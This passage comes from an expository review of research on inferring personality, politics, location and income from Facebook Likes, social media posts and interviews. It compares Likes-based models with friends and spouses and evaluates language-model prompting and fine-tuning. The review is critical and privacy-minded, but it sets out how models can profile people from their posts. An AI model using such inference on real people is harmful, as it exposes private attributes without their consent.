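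Correcting a correlation for questionnaire error doesn't improve the predictions themselves. An employer who has estimated a candidate's openness from Likes has the same estimate whether the reported correlation is 0.43 or, after correction, 0.61. The corrected figure is a reasonable guess at how well the estimate tracks true openness, if the errors are random, but it doesn't describe how often the estimate will match anything the employer can observe. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of predictions from Facebook data, found an average correlation of 0.34 and concluded that such predictions cannot be used to assess individuals. Correcting for a questionnaire reliability of 0.71 would raise that average only to 0.40.

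Correcting a correlation only for the questionnaire's unreliability does not remove the noise in the footprint, so the result still describes an estimate that someone could make. Correcting for the unreliability of the model's estimates as well gives a higher figure, but it assumes a noise-free footprint, which nobody has. If the estimates from Likes had a reliability of 0.70, the double correction would raise a correlation of 0.43 to 0.73.

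Correcting a correlation for measurement error can give very different results depending on which reliability estimate is used. The BFI-10, a popular ten-item questionnaire, measures each trait with two statements. In *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates*, the two openness statements had a split-half reliability (an estimate from the agreement between two halves of a scale) of only 0.36 on one occasion. But *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education* notes that the questionnaire's retest correlations average about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.43 becomes 0.72 when corrected with the first figure and 0.50 with the second. Readers therefore need to know which reliability was used, and preferably the uncorrected correlation too.

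### Errors that a retest cannot find

Spearman's formula corrects only for random error. Someone who flatters themselves in the same way both times they take a questionnaire will look perfectly reliable. A man who wants to seem cultured may rate his imagination too highly and like a museum's page for the same reason. His questionnaire and his digital footprint then both overstate his imagination, which breaks the formula's assumption that errors are unrelated and makes the model look more accurate than it is.

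Kyllonen and Kell describe self-reports as measures of *self-concept*, the picture people have of themselves. They cite a meta-analysis in which people told to make a good impression raised their Big Five scores by 0.48 to 0.65 standard deviations. People can fake their answers, though the evidence on how often they do so unprompted is mixed. The volunteers in the 2013 study had less reason to fake than job applicants would, but they could still have flattered themselves without meaning to.

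People also judge themselves by different standards. Because the IPIP has respondents compare themselves with people they know, a woman from a family of painters may call herself unimaginative when most strangers would disagree. One remedy is to have respondents rate short descriptions of other people on the same scale, to show how strictly they rate. The PISA school survey of 2012 did this with imaginary teachers. One set homework every other day and always returned the answers before examinations, while another set it once a week and never returned the answers in time. Students rated how much each teacher cared about students' learning. Students with lower test scores more often gave two teachers the same rating or put them in the wrong order. Kyllonen and Kell infer that a questionnaire score partly reflects how well a person understands the task.

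### Reading the gap as authenticity

If self-reports are biased, a gap between questionnaire and footprint might contain information about the person. Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020), in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, treated it this way. They took 10,560 Facebook users who had filled in a personality questionnaire and rated their life satisfaction. For 9,237 of them, the researchers had personality estimates from Likes, and for 3,215 they had estimates from the wording of status updates. They put all the scores on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and defined

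authenticity = −√(sum over the five traits of (self-rating − estimate)²)

A user whose self-ratings match the estimates exactly gets 0, the highest possible value. A user who rates herself one standard deviation more extraverted than the estimate from her Likes, and matches on the other four traits, gets −1.

Users with higher authenticity reported somewhat greater life satisfaction. When authenticity was measured using Likes, users one standard deviation higher in authenticity were 0.11 standard deviations higher in satisfaction, so authenticity explained about 1% of the variance in satisfaction. The 0.11 fell to 0.05 when Bailey and colleagues controlled for the personality traits themselves and for how extreme each user's profile was. With status updates, the same controls reduced the figure from 0.09 to 0.03. Of 16 versions of the analysis, 11 gave a statistically significant positive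 link and none gave a negative one.

Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of authenticity treats any gap between a person's estimated personality and their self-rating as an attempt to look better online. But the estimates are rough. On average across the traits, they correlated 0.56 with self-ratings for Likes and 0.41 for status updates. Two standardised scores that correlate at r typically differ by √(2(1 − r)), or 0.94 standard deviations per trait for Likes and 1.09 for status updates. Even two attempts at the same questionnaire by the same person would typically differ by 0.63 if its reliability were 0.80. The measure therefore counts questionnaire error and the model's mistakes as inauthenticity.

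Bailey and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more favourably than their Facebook data suggested tended to be less satisfied, while rating oneself less favourably had no effect. This fits badly with the interpretation that the gap comes from polished profiles, because polishing would be expected to make the footprint look better than the self-rating. The result suggests that the gap reflects flattering questionnaire answers at least as much as flattering profiles.

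The researchers also ran an experiment in which they asked 90 students to post authentically for one week and in an idealised way for another, in random order. They had planned for 200 students, but the COVID-19 pandemic closed their laboratory. After the first week, the two groups did not differ in well-being or in how authentic they felt they had been. When the researchers compared each student's two weeks, mood and positive feelings were moderately higher after the authentic week (by 0.43 and 0.45 standard deviations), but they detected no change in life satisfaction. This is some evidence that posting honestly feels better, but it does not show that the gap measures honesty, because the experiment did not use the gap.

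The gap probably contains a little information, since random noise alone would not easily explain its link to satisfaction. But no one can separate the information from the error for a single person. A company would therefore have very weak grounds for telling Dan that his questionnaire answers were dishonest because his Likes implied otherwise.

### Observers and behaviour as alternative yardsticks

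Ratings by other people are an obvious alternative because the raters do not share the respondent's vanity, but they see only part of the person's life. Kyllonen and Kell put the correlation between self-reports and observers' reports at 0.29 to 0.41. Agreement tends to be higher when the raters know the person. Henry and colleagues cite a study of 2,863 pairs of students and people who knew them, in which the correlations ranged from 0.46 for honesty-humility to 0.61 for emotionality. For sincerity, one of the narrower traits, the correlation was only 0.20. This could be because others judge sincerity poorly or because people judge their own poorly, and the correlation does not show which.

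Strangers' ratings are a worse measure of personality than self-reports. Novikov and colleagues note that strangers agree with each other about a person far more than they agree with the person's self-report. They also found that models tend to predict strangers' impressions more accurately than self-reports, sometimes on the same data. This is unsurprising, because a stranger watching a short video and a model processing it both have only surface cues. A model whose predictions correlate highly with strangers' impressions is useful for predicting how someone will come across, but much less useful for knowing what they are like.

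Traits can also be measured from behaviour, which avoids relying on opinions. Kyllonen and Kell describe a study of Italian law students that measured procrastination by how late the students enrolled each year. Enrolling promptly correlated 0.42 with the number of exams passed, and students' own ratings of how much they procrastinate correlated less strongly. But a student's lateness in one year correlated only 0.33 to 0.47 with their lateness the next, lower than the retest figure for openness in 2013. A student may enrol late because of illness or money trouble. A single act is a noisy sign of a trait for the same reason that a single questionnaire statement is, so a fair behavioural measure would have to average over many acts.

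Checking a model against several measures can reveal problems that one correlation with a self-report would miss. Estimated openness, for example, should correlate more strongly with questionnaire openness than with other traits. Novikov and colleagues found that few studies report enough to check this. In two that did, the estimated traits correlated more strongly with each other than the questionnaire traits did, and the correlation between an estimated trait and its own questionnaire score was often weaker than the correlations between different traits. In a separate study of software developers, two dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in all five estimated traits. Such a model may be detecting something real about people, such as their age or how much they write, rather than five separate traits.

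## Likes compared with the judgement of friends, family and spouses

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model's estimates of people's traits with ratings by people who knew them. It is the source of the 0.56 correlation that Kyllonen and Kell cite for a later model trained on Likes. Stanford, where Kosinski then worked, announced the study with a headline calling computers "better judges of personality than friends and family". The evidence for that claim is strong for a single friend, weaker for relatives and weakest for spouses.

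### The design and the results

The study started with 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers built models from the Likes of 70,520 of them. As in the 2013 study, they arranged Likes in a table of users and pages and used cross-validation, but this time they fitted a LASSO regression for each trait directly to the table. LASSO penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, so each estimate depends on a limited number of informative pages.

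Participants' Facebook friends described them on a 10-item questionnaire, with two items per trait. Each of 17,622 participants was rated by one friend, and a smaller group was rated by two, which let the researchers check how far friends agree with each other.

Averaged over the five traits, friends' ratings correlated 0.49 with participants' self-ratings. The model's estimates correlated 0.56 for someone with 227 Likes, the average number at the time, and 0.66 for participants with more than 500. By the median-split formula that converted a correlation of 0.40 to 63%, a friend would place about 66 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, while the model would place about 69 with 227 Likes and 73 with more than 500.

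Youyou and colleagues took their figures for spouses, relatives and colleagues from *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), a meta-analysis of personality ratings of about 44,000 people in 263 samples, rather than collecting these ratings themselves. The table shows the meta-analysis figures, averaged over the five traits, and the number of Likes at which the model overtook each kind of judge. The corrected figures allow for the unreliability of both the self-rating and the other person's rating, estimated from retests.

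| Judge | Agreement with self-rating, uncorrected | Corrected | Likes the model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work colleague | 0.20 | 0.26 | 10 |
| Person sharing a home | 0.34 | 0.44 | 70 |
| Friend | 0.35 | 0.47 | 70 |
| Family member | 0.43 | 0.56 | 150 |
| Spouse | 0.45 | 0.58 | 300 |

The family row can mislead because it includes spouses. Parents alone reach only 0.44 after correction, less than friends, although they have known the person longest. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents may see their children too favorably or remember them as they were in childhood. The threshold of 150 Likes presumably refers to relatives other than spouses, since the model needed more than that to reach 0.56.

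Spouses had typically known the person for 19 years, and the model's accuracy with 227 Likes was within 0.02 of theirs. Youyou and colleagues treated the two as comparable, which is about the strongest conclusion the evidence supports. The spouses rated different people from those the model judged, in different decades and on different questionnaires, and these differences could easily produce a gap of 0.02 in either direction.

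### An uneven contest

The friends answered two questions per trait, while the model learned from a questionnaire with twenty. Two answers give a noisy rating, so the researchers corrected the correlations for measurement error (disattenuation) before comparing them. This favoured the friends, because the correction is larger for noisier measures. The friends' corrected correlation of 0.49 is also close to the 0.47 in the meta-analysis, which covers many questionnaires of different lengths, so the short form probably doesn't explain why they did worse than the model.

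The model had another advantage that no correction removes. It was trained on tens of thousands of self-ratings, the same measure used to judge its accuracy, so it learned how people with certain tastes describe themselves. If fans of a museum's page tend to overrate their own imagination, the model learns to overrate it too. A friend who knows one of these fans well might give a lower, more accurate score, which the study would count as an error.

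Friends also differ in how strictly they rate, as people do when they rate themselves, while a model applies the same rule to everyone. Across thousands of friends, these differences lower the correlation even if every friend ranks their own acquaintances perfectly.

Averaging several friends' ratings removes much of the noise in a single friend's rating. Connelly and Ones found that two friends' ratings of the same person correlate about 0.40. Using that figure, the usual formula for averaging raters implies that the average of five friends' ratings would correlate about 0.49 with the self-rating before any correction, compared with 0.35 for one friend and 0.45 for a spouse. Correcting for noise in the self-ratings would raise the five-friend figure to about 0.59, roughly level with the model at 300 Likes, so the headline should have specified a single friend.

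Connelly and Ones found that ratings by others predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. So when a friend disagrees with someone's self-rating, the friend is sometimes right, but gets no credit for it in a study that scores judges by their agreement with self-ratings. This doesn't show that friends would have predicted job performance better than the model, which would need a direct comparison.

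Given a couple of hundred of your Likes, a model predicts how you will describe yourself somewhat better than one of your friends does, and about as well as spouses generally do. It can do this for millions of people at almost no cost, which matters more for privacy than whether it is more or less accurate than a spouse.

### Different information

The model's estimates and the friends' ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 after controlling for self-ratings. So when the model's estimate of someone's extraversion was higher than their self-rating, their friend's rating was only slightly more likely than chance to be higher too. Youyou and colleagues concluded that people and models capture largely different aspects of personality.

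The low figure also weakens the idea, mentioned in connection with authenticity, that footprints reveal the real person behind a flattering self-report. If Likes revealed a truth that the questionnaire hid, friends would often know it too, and their ratings would differ from the self-rating in the same direction as the model's, but they hardly do. Most of the model's disagreement with self-ratings is probably error or something friends can't see.

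A friend and the model should judge personality better together than either does alone, because their errors are nearly unrelated. The model's judgement correlates 0.56 with the self-rating and the friend's correlates 0.49, while the partial correlation between the two judgements, controlling for the self-rating, is only 0.07. Given these figures, the best weighted combination would correlate about 0.65 with the self-rating, which is almost as high as the model's peak for people with more than 500 Likes.

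### Agreement between models

Youyou and colleagues also tested whether different judges of the same person agree. They split each participant's Likes into two random halves and built a separate model on each. The two models' estimates correlated at 0.62, compared with 0.38 for two friends' ratings.

Agreement between judges is a weaker sign of accuracy than it seems. Connelly and Ones found that, after correction, strangers who watched the same person agreed with each other about extraversion at 0.48, while people who lived with the person agreed at only 0.34. Yet the housemates' ratings correlated at 0.48 with the person's own, compared with 0.27 for the strangers' ratings. Strangers agree partly because they see the same few minutes of behaviour and share the same stereotypes. The two models have even more in common, since they learned from the same people's self-ratings by the same method.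 Friends from work and school know someone in different settings, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in how that person behaves.

### Predicting outcomes

The study's last test used 13 outcomes that earlier studies had linked to personality, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health, as the benchmark instead of self-ratings. It compared how well the model's scores, friends' ratings and self-ratings predicted each outcome. The model's scores predicted 12 of the 13 better than the friends' ratings did, with life satisfaction the exception. They also predicted some outcomes, such as substance use, better than the self-ratings did.

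The model's ability to predict outcomes it had not been trained on is the strongest evidence in its favour. But this doesn't necessarily mean it measured personality more accurately than friends did. Likes predict politics, age and smoking directly. If liberal users tend to be open, the model gives weight to liberal pages when it estimates openness, and its openness score will predict politics partly because the score already reflects politics. Liberal pages would then be a proxy cue, a feature that predicts a trait only because both are associated with something else. A friend's rating of someone's imagination is less likely to contain such a cue. Some of the outcomes also came from Facebook, as the Likes did.

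A stricter test would check whether the estimated scores still predict political attitudes among people of the same age and gender with the same self-rated traits. If they do, the extra information comes from something other than the trait as the questionnaire measures it. That matters a lot to a psychologist, though hardly at all to an advertiser. Novikov and colleagues describe the evidence on how estimated traits relate to outside variables as mixed.

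### Which traits people and Likes pick up

Both people and models judge some traits more accurately than others. In the next table, the columns for one friend and a spouse are uncorrected correlations from Connelly and Ones. The other two columns come from *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020). One is its entry for the 2015 study, based on 1,919 people, and the other is its pooled estimate for Facebook data in general. The entry for the 2015 study averages 0.43 instead of 0.56, probably in large part because it is uncorrected.

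| Trait | One friend | Spouse | Likes, 2015 study | Facebook data, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

On these figures, the 2015 model is close to a spouse in accuracy and clearly more accurate than one friend. The typical Facebook model is only as accurate as the friend.

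Openness is the only trait that the model judges more accurately than spouses do. Connelly and Ones explain differences between traits partly by how visible each trait is in outward behaviour. Extraversion is highly visible, and even strangers pick up some of it. Openness mostly concerns thoughts and interests, which people don't readily share with new acquaintances. People who merely lived in the same dormitory or house agreed with self-ratings of openness at only 0.15 after correction, while roommates reached 0.60. Likes are a list of interests, so they provide evidence that a casual acquaintance lacks. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, also found a link between openness and Likes in a newly recruited sample of 601 Facebook users, most of them young women. Those who scored higher on openness had liked more pages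 about artistic interests, in records going back as far as ten years before the questionnaire.

Agreeableness is hard to judge, whether by people or by a model using Likes. Two friends rating the same person agree less about agreeableness than about any other trait. Connelly and Ones suspect this is because how agreeable someone seems depends on how much the rater likes them. That can't explain the model's difficulty, but agreeable people may have no distinctive taste in pages.

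Friends' advantage over strangers in judging personality is their closeness to the person, which contact alone doesn't provide. Connelly and Ones describe a study by Kurtz and Sherker of students assigned to share a room with someone they had never met. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings agreed with self-ratings about as well as a work colleague's, except on conscientiousness. After fifteen weeks, they agreed as well as a friend's or relative's.

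People judge personality far less accurately when they have only a digital footprint. For *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, Wu and Zheng (2019) collected the last 20 status updates of each of 123 Chinese students and removed names, profile pictures, likes and comments. Between 14 and 16 other students read each set and rated the writer. A single reader's ratings correlated between 0.07 and 0.15 with the writer's self-rating, depending on the trait. The average of all the readers' ratings correlated between 0.17 and 0.27. Twenty updates are much less material than 227 Likes, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 2015 model's either. They do suggest that friends' accuracy comes from knowing the person much more than from skill at reading profiles.

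### Pooled results

The 2015 result is high for its field. The averages given earlier, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, come from *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018). Marengo and Montag saw two weaknesses in that analysis. It included studies that only correlated traits with single indicators of activity, and it left out many studies because they shared a data source. Their update covered only models that predict traits from Facebook data, and it used a method that allows for shared data so that it could keep the overlapping studies. It pooled 107 correlations from 23 studies into an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.43).

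Correlations vary widely around that average, and about 89% of the variation is between studies. At the high end, Wald and colleagues (2012) reported correlations from 0.61 to 0.77 for 537 users, and Markovikj and colleagues (2013) reported 0.59 to 0.71 for 250. Neither study tested its model on people outside the data used to fit it, so these figures are probably a poor guide to accuracy for new users. At the low end, one of Golbeck's (2016) samples, with 69 users, gave correlations as low as −0.35.

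Surprisingly, Marengo and Montag found no significant difference between studies with and without cross-validation. The likely reason is that the studies without it include both the inflated results and the negative ones, which average out. Their finding that demographic data raise the correlation by 0.24 should also be treated with caution, because only a few studies used such data, including the two with inflated results. The 23 studies are also hard to count as separate confirmations, because 17 of them used the myPersonality data and so largely describe the same pool of volunteers.

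Settanni and colleagues found the same average correlation of 0.34 for personality across several social media platforms, using 18 independent results. They also pooled nine results for psychological well-being, including depression and anxiety, and got 0.37. Three results for intelligence averaged 0.29. The differences are small, and these results give no reason to think that personality is unusually easy to infer from digital footprints.

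A larger review, *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), seems to reverse the main 2015 finding. It pooled studies of human judges and of computer prediction separately. Human judges, in 30 samples covering 24,124 people, agreed with self-reports at between 0.38 for neuroticism and 0.57 for openness. Computer models averaged 0.30 across 534 results from 42 studies.

Hinds and Joinson's comparison doesn't refute that of Youyou and colleagues, who tested friends and a model on one pool of volunteers against the same questionnaire. Hinds and Joinson compared two separate literatures, and their computer average includes weak models built from small samples or from other sources, such as videos and smartphones. Their human judges also did far better than the strangers in Connelly and Ones, who reached only about 0.17 after correction, so the judges, the material or the corrections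 must have differed. Youyou and colleagues' 2015 study compared one of the best models available with an ordinary friend, and anyone who buys personality estimates from an ordinary model shouldn't expect the same result.

### Diminishing returns from more Likes

Accuracy in the 2015 study rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of Likes. The researchers fitted their models to people with at least 20 Likes and estimated accuracy below that by drawing random subsets of 1 to 19 Likes. The published thresholds fall close to a simple curve:

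r ≈ 0.26 + 0.22 × log₁₀(number of Likes / 10)

A logarithmic curve, fitted roughly to a handful of points, matches them well. It gives an accuracy of 0.26 at 10 Likes, 0.48 at 100, 0.56 at 227 and 0.58 at 300. Each doubling of the number of Likes adds about 0.07. Going from 10 Likes to 100 adds 0.22, and so does going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as many additional Likes.

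Later Likes add little partly because they repeat information the model already has. The fortieth heavy metal band someone Likes reveals less about them than the first. If the curve continued, a correlation of 0.70 would take about 1,000 Likes and 0.90 would take about 8,000. The curve probably wouldn't continue that far, because no correlation can exceed 1 and Likes can't contain information about parts of a personality that never affect what someone clicks.

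The average of 227 Likes makes the model look more accurate than it is for a typical user, because a few heavy users pull the average up. The median user in the 2013 study had 68 Likes, and at that number the curve gives an accuracy of about 0.44, about the same as a housemate's and slightly below a friend's. Asking one friend would improve the estimate for that user more than waiting for another 68 Likes.

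## What language models infer from posts and conversations

Researchers can record a Like as a 1 in a table, but they have to turn a post into numbers, or have a language model read it, before they can infer anything about the writer.

### From word lists to prompts

The oldest method counts words from lists that psychologists wrote in advance. The best-known program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, sorts words into categories such as negative emotion and first-person pronouns, then reports each category's share of the text. In "I was so worried about my exam that I cried", two of the ten words express negative emotion (20%) and three are first-person pronouns (30%). A regression then relates these percentages to questionnaire scores, as it does with Likes. The categories are easy to understand but crude, because "not worried" still counts as negative emotion and words missing from the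 lists are ignored.

In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz and colleagues analyzed Facebook messages from 75,000 volunteers who had completed personality tests. They looked for any words and phrases that correlated with each trait, instead of starting from word lists. They also used *topics*, clusters of words that software groups automatically because they tend to occur in the same messages. Park, Schwartz and colleagues used this approach to build a personality measure in *Automatic personality assessment through social media language* (2015). They trained a model on 66,732 Facebook users and tested it on 4,824 others. Its estimates correlated about 0.38 with self-ratings on average, which is in the usual range for digital footprints.

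Such a model still treats words separately, so what it learns about "exam" doesn't carry over to "finals". Embeddings reduce this problem by giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A small regression can then learn from a few hundred people, although the individual numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret.

Prompting a language model does not require this training, whether the model rates the traits directly or answers a questionnaire as the text's author would.

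### Location, income and politics

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and colleagues, made prompting a privacy concern. They gave language models real Reddit comments and had them guess the writer's location, income, sex and other attributes. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as human readers and took roughly 1/240 of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

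People determined the correct answers by reading the comments and searching for clues, so the 85% figure applies to writers who left clues that a person could find, and many writers leave none.

Later work has also looked at defences. In one example from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), a model tries to place a Reddit user in one of five income bands. In their comments, the user complains about the price of a haircut in Zurich and mentions "having high income", so the task requires little inference. The defence adds a machine-optimised string of odd text to the comments to disrupt the guess.

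A careful test should therefore separate what people disclose from what a model infers. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a model that estimates where Reddit users live from their words, communities and posting times. Reddit doesn't record users' home towns, so the training labels come from users who mentioned where they live. The researchers repeated their evaluation without explicit mentions of location to see how much the model depended on them.

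In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) compared how well several attributes could be inferred from the same kind of text. They used PANDORA, a collection of comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, country, age or Myers–Briggs type. Myers–Briggs is a popular personality scheme that sorts people by four either/or preferences, such as introverted or extraverted. They trained simple classifiers to predict these attributes from embeddings of more than a million comments.

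Agarwalla and Sayer measured performance by *macro F1*. The F1 for one group combines the share of people the model puts in the group who belong there with the share of the group's members it identifies, and macro F1 is the average across groups. With two groups of equal size, guessing at random scores about 0.50 and always naming the same group scores 0.33. The improvement they reported over always naming the most common group was 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for living in the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for the four Myers–Briggs preferences.

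These improvements are smaller than they look. If the groups are equal in size, an improvement of 0.25 means a macro F1 of about 0.59, and an improvement of 0.20 means about 0.54, which is barely better than a coin toss. The researchers also picked the most promising combinations of community and attribute beforehand. So a single comment reveals a little about the writer's gender and hardly anything about their personality type.

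Models infer political alignment much more accurately when they can draw on many texts by the same person. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users, half from r/Conservative and half from r/democrats. They excluded comments posted in those two communities. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B predicted the writer's party from each text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

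GPT-4o's results from a single text were modest, with a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. It did about as well as chance when its confidence rating was lowest, but scored above 0.8 when the rating was highest. Lee and colleagues then took a majority vote over the texts the model was most confident about. This gave 0.685 for Debate.org users and 0.799 for Reddit users using only texts from non-political categories, and 0.750 and 0.829 with openly political texts.

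Combining texts makes a model's guesses about a person's politics more accurate. If the model guesses correctly from each text 62% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over nine texts is correct about 77% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, because someone with unusual tastes for their party will mislead the model repeatedly, but a long posting history still makes politics much easier to infer than any single post does.

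"Not political" here describes the category a text was filed under, so a debate about abortion filed under Health counts as not political, though most people would call it political. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the models after removing texts that trained classifiers judged to be political, and both models still did well. The models performed best in categories that shared vocabulary and users with politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from arguments about religion and 0.698 from arguments about science, but lower from arguments about sports, music and films. Words associated with high confidence included "tax" and "climate", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

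For comparison, the AUC of 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans by their Likes would mean about 77% correct if the two groups were equally large. GPT-4o did about as well on Reddit without training on labelled users. However, Lee and colleagues chose Reddit users whose comments had been upvoted by fellow partisans, and the model had only two parties to choose from. People who switch parties between elections would be harder to classify, and the study doesn't show how much harder.

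### Why politics and location are easier than traits

People often state facts about themselves or mention details that reveal them. For example, a commuter's mention of a hook turn is nearly enough to place them in Melbourne. But no single remark establishes that somebody is conscientious, because a trait is an average over thousands of occasions and a post describes only one, such as the time a disorganised person wrote a well-organised complaint.

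Politics falls somewhere in between, because American partisans share communities and vocabularies, and a model trained on enough internet text can learn which words go with which party. Extraverts don't have comparable communities or vocabularies.

Trait predictions are also checked against a less reliable measure than predictions of facts such as a person's town, because questionnaire scores contain measurement error. In the interview data described below, the two statements measuring openness had an alpha of only 0.43. By Spearman's formula, even perfect estimates of everyone's true openness would correlate only about 0.65 with those scores.

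Some of the gap comes from study design. Lee and colleagues compared committed Democrats with committed Republicans, while personality studies also include people in the middle. Extraversion would look easier to infer if researchers tested only the most and least extraverted people. Agarwalla and Sayer, whose comparison is fairer in this respect, found that gender, country and age were only slightly easier to infer than personality.

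### Tests on the Big Five

In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman used interviews in which American adults talked about recent experiences, often stressful ones. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rated the participants' personalities from the transcripts, without training for the task. The researchers compared these ratings with the participants' answers to the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness with GPT-4.1 mini.

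The models gave nearly the same ratings in repeated runs, but most of the ratings were wrong. They also rated people too favourably, putting nearly 300 more people in the top category for agreeableness and conscientiousness than the questionnaire, which put about 100 there.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, reanalyzed 518 of these interviews using several trained methods. One was *fine-tuning*, which continues a language model's training on examples of the task, here transcripts paired with questionnaire scores. The table shows how strongly each method's estimates correlated with self-ratings.

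| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, GPT-5 mini | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Embeddings (text-embedding-3-large) with ridge regression | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, first run | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, second run | −0.14 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

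Prompting failed again with a newer model, and telling it to reason step by step didn't help. Training on the same transcripts helped a great deal for some traits. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the language contains information about personality, but that a model needs labelled examples to predict questionnaire scores from it.

The 0.72 for conscientiousness is suspiciously high. Spouses who had known each other for years reached only 0.46 in Connelly and Ones's meta-analysis, and these interviews were mostly about coping with difficult events. The participants came from five studies with different interview questions, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered injury or trauma, first-year students and adults from the community. A transcript about a first big fire identifies its speaker as a firefighter. If the groups rated themselves differently on average,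 a trained model could do well partly by recognising the group, using the interview topic as a proxy cue. Testing the model within a single group would show how much of the 0.72 remains without that cue.

The results for the trained models are also uncertain because Zhu and colleagues tested them on a single split, with about 104 people. In a sample that small, a true correlation of 0.30 for extraversion could easily be measured as 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in another. More training data didn't improve the embedding regression. With a smaller embedding model, the average correlation was 0.31 after training on 82 people and 0.27 after training on 414.

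Other researchers have reported better results from prompting alone. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, score people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Zhu and colleagues describe the scores' agreement with self-reports as moderate, and suggest that unconstrained narratives may reveal more than answers to an interviewer's questions. That's plausible, since people speaking freely can turn to whatever preoccupies them.

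The prompt also affects accuracy. Tan, Kwan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting-in-a-Series*, tested GPT-4o on 2,467 essays whose writers were labelled high or low on each trait. When the model reasoned about an essay and classified it in one go, its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right among high and low scorers) was 51% to 60%. When it first summarised the writer's personality, then chose from a list of 77 narrower traits, and only then classified the summary, its balanced accuracy rose to between 65% and 71%. If the result holds on other texts, staged prompting is more accurate than the 63% that a correlation of 0.40 implies.

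Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues reported much weaker results in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, where models classified writers as high or low on each trait from Facebook posts, Reddit comments and the same collection of essays. They tested 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and dataset, using GPT-4 and four small open models. The model reached an F1 of at least 0.5 for both the high and the low group in only 13 of them. Longer prompts that described each trait in detail made the models more likely to classify writers as high on it, whether or not they were.

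### Answering a questionnaire as somebody else

In November 2026 the same research group published *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test of whether models had learned anything about the individual. The study used 125 Facebook users from the myPersonality data who had each written at least 25 posts, typically about 870 words in total. GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were asked to answer the 60 statements of the BFI-2, another Big Five questionnaire, as the author of the posts would. The researchers then scored the answers from 1 to 5 and compared them with the users' actual scores.

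They also ran each model without any posts to see its default answers. As another baseline, they drew a random score for each person from the distribution of scores in an earlier sample of more than 130,000 internet users.

The researchers reported the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between predicted and actual scores. The table below shows some of their figures. The last column, added here for comparison, estimates the error from giving everyone the sample's average score.

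| Trait and model | With the user's posts | Without posts | Random draw | Same score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Openness, Gemma | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism, Gemma | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

The models easily beat the random draw, but Gemma did slightly better without reading any posts. The posts helped in some cases. When Llama had the whole questionnaire in one prompt, they reduced its error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, mainly because its default answers were so bad.

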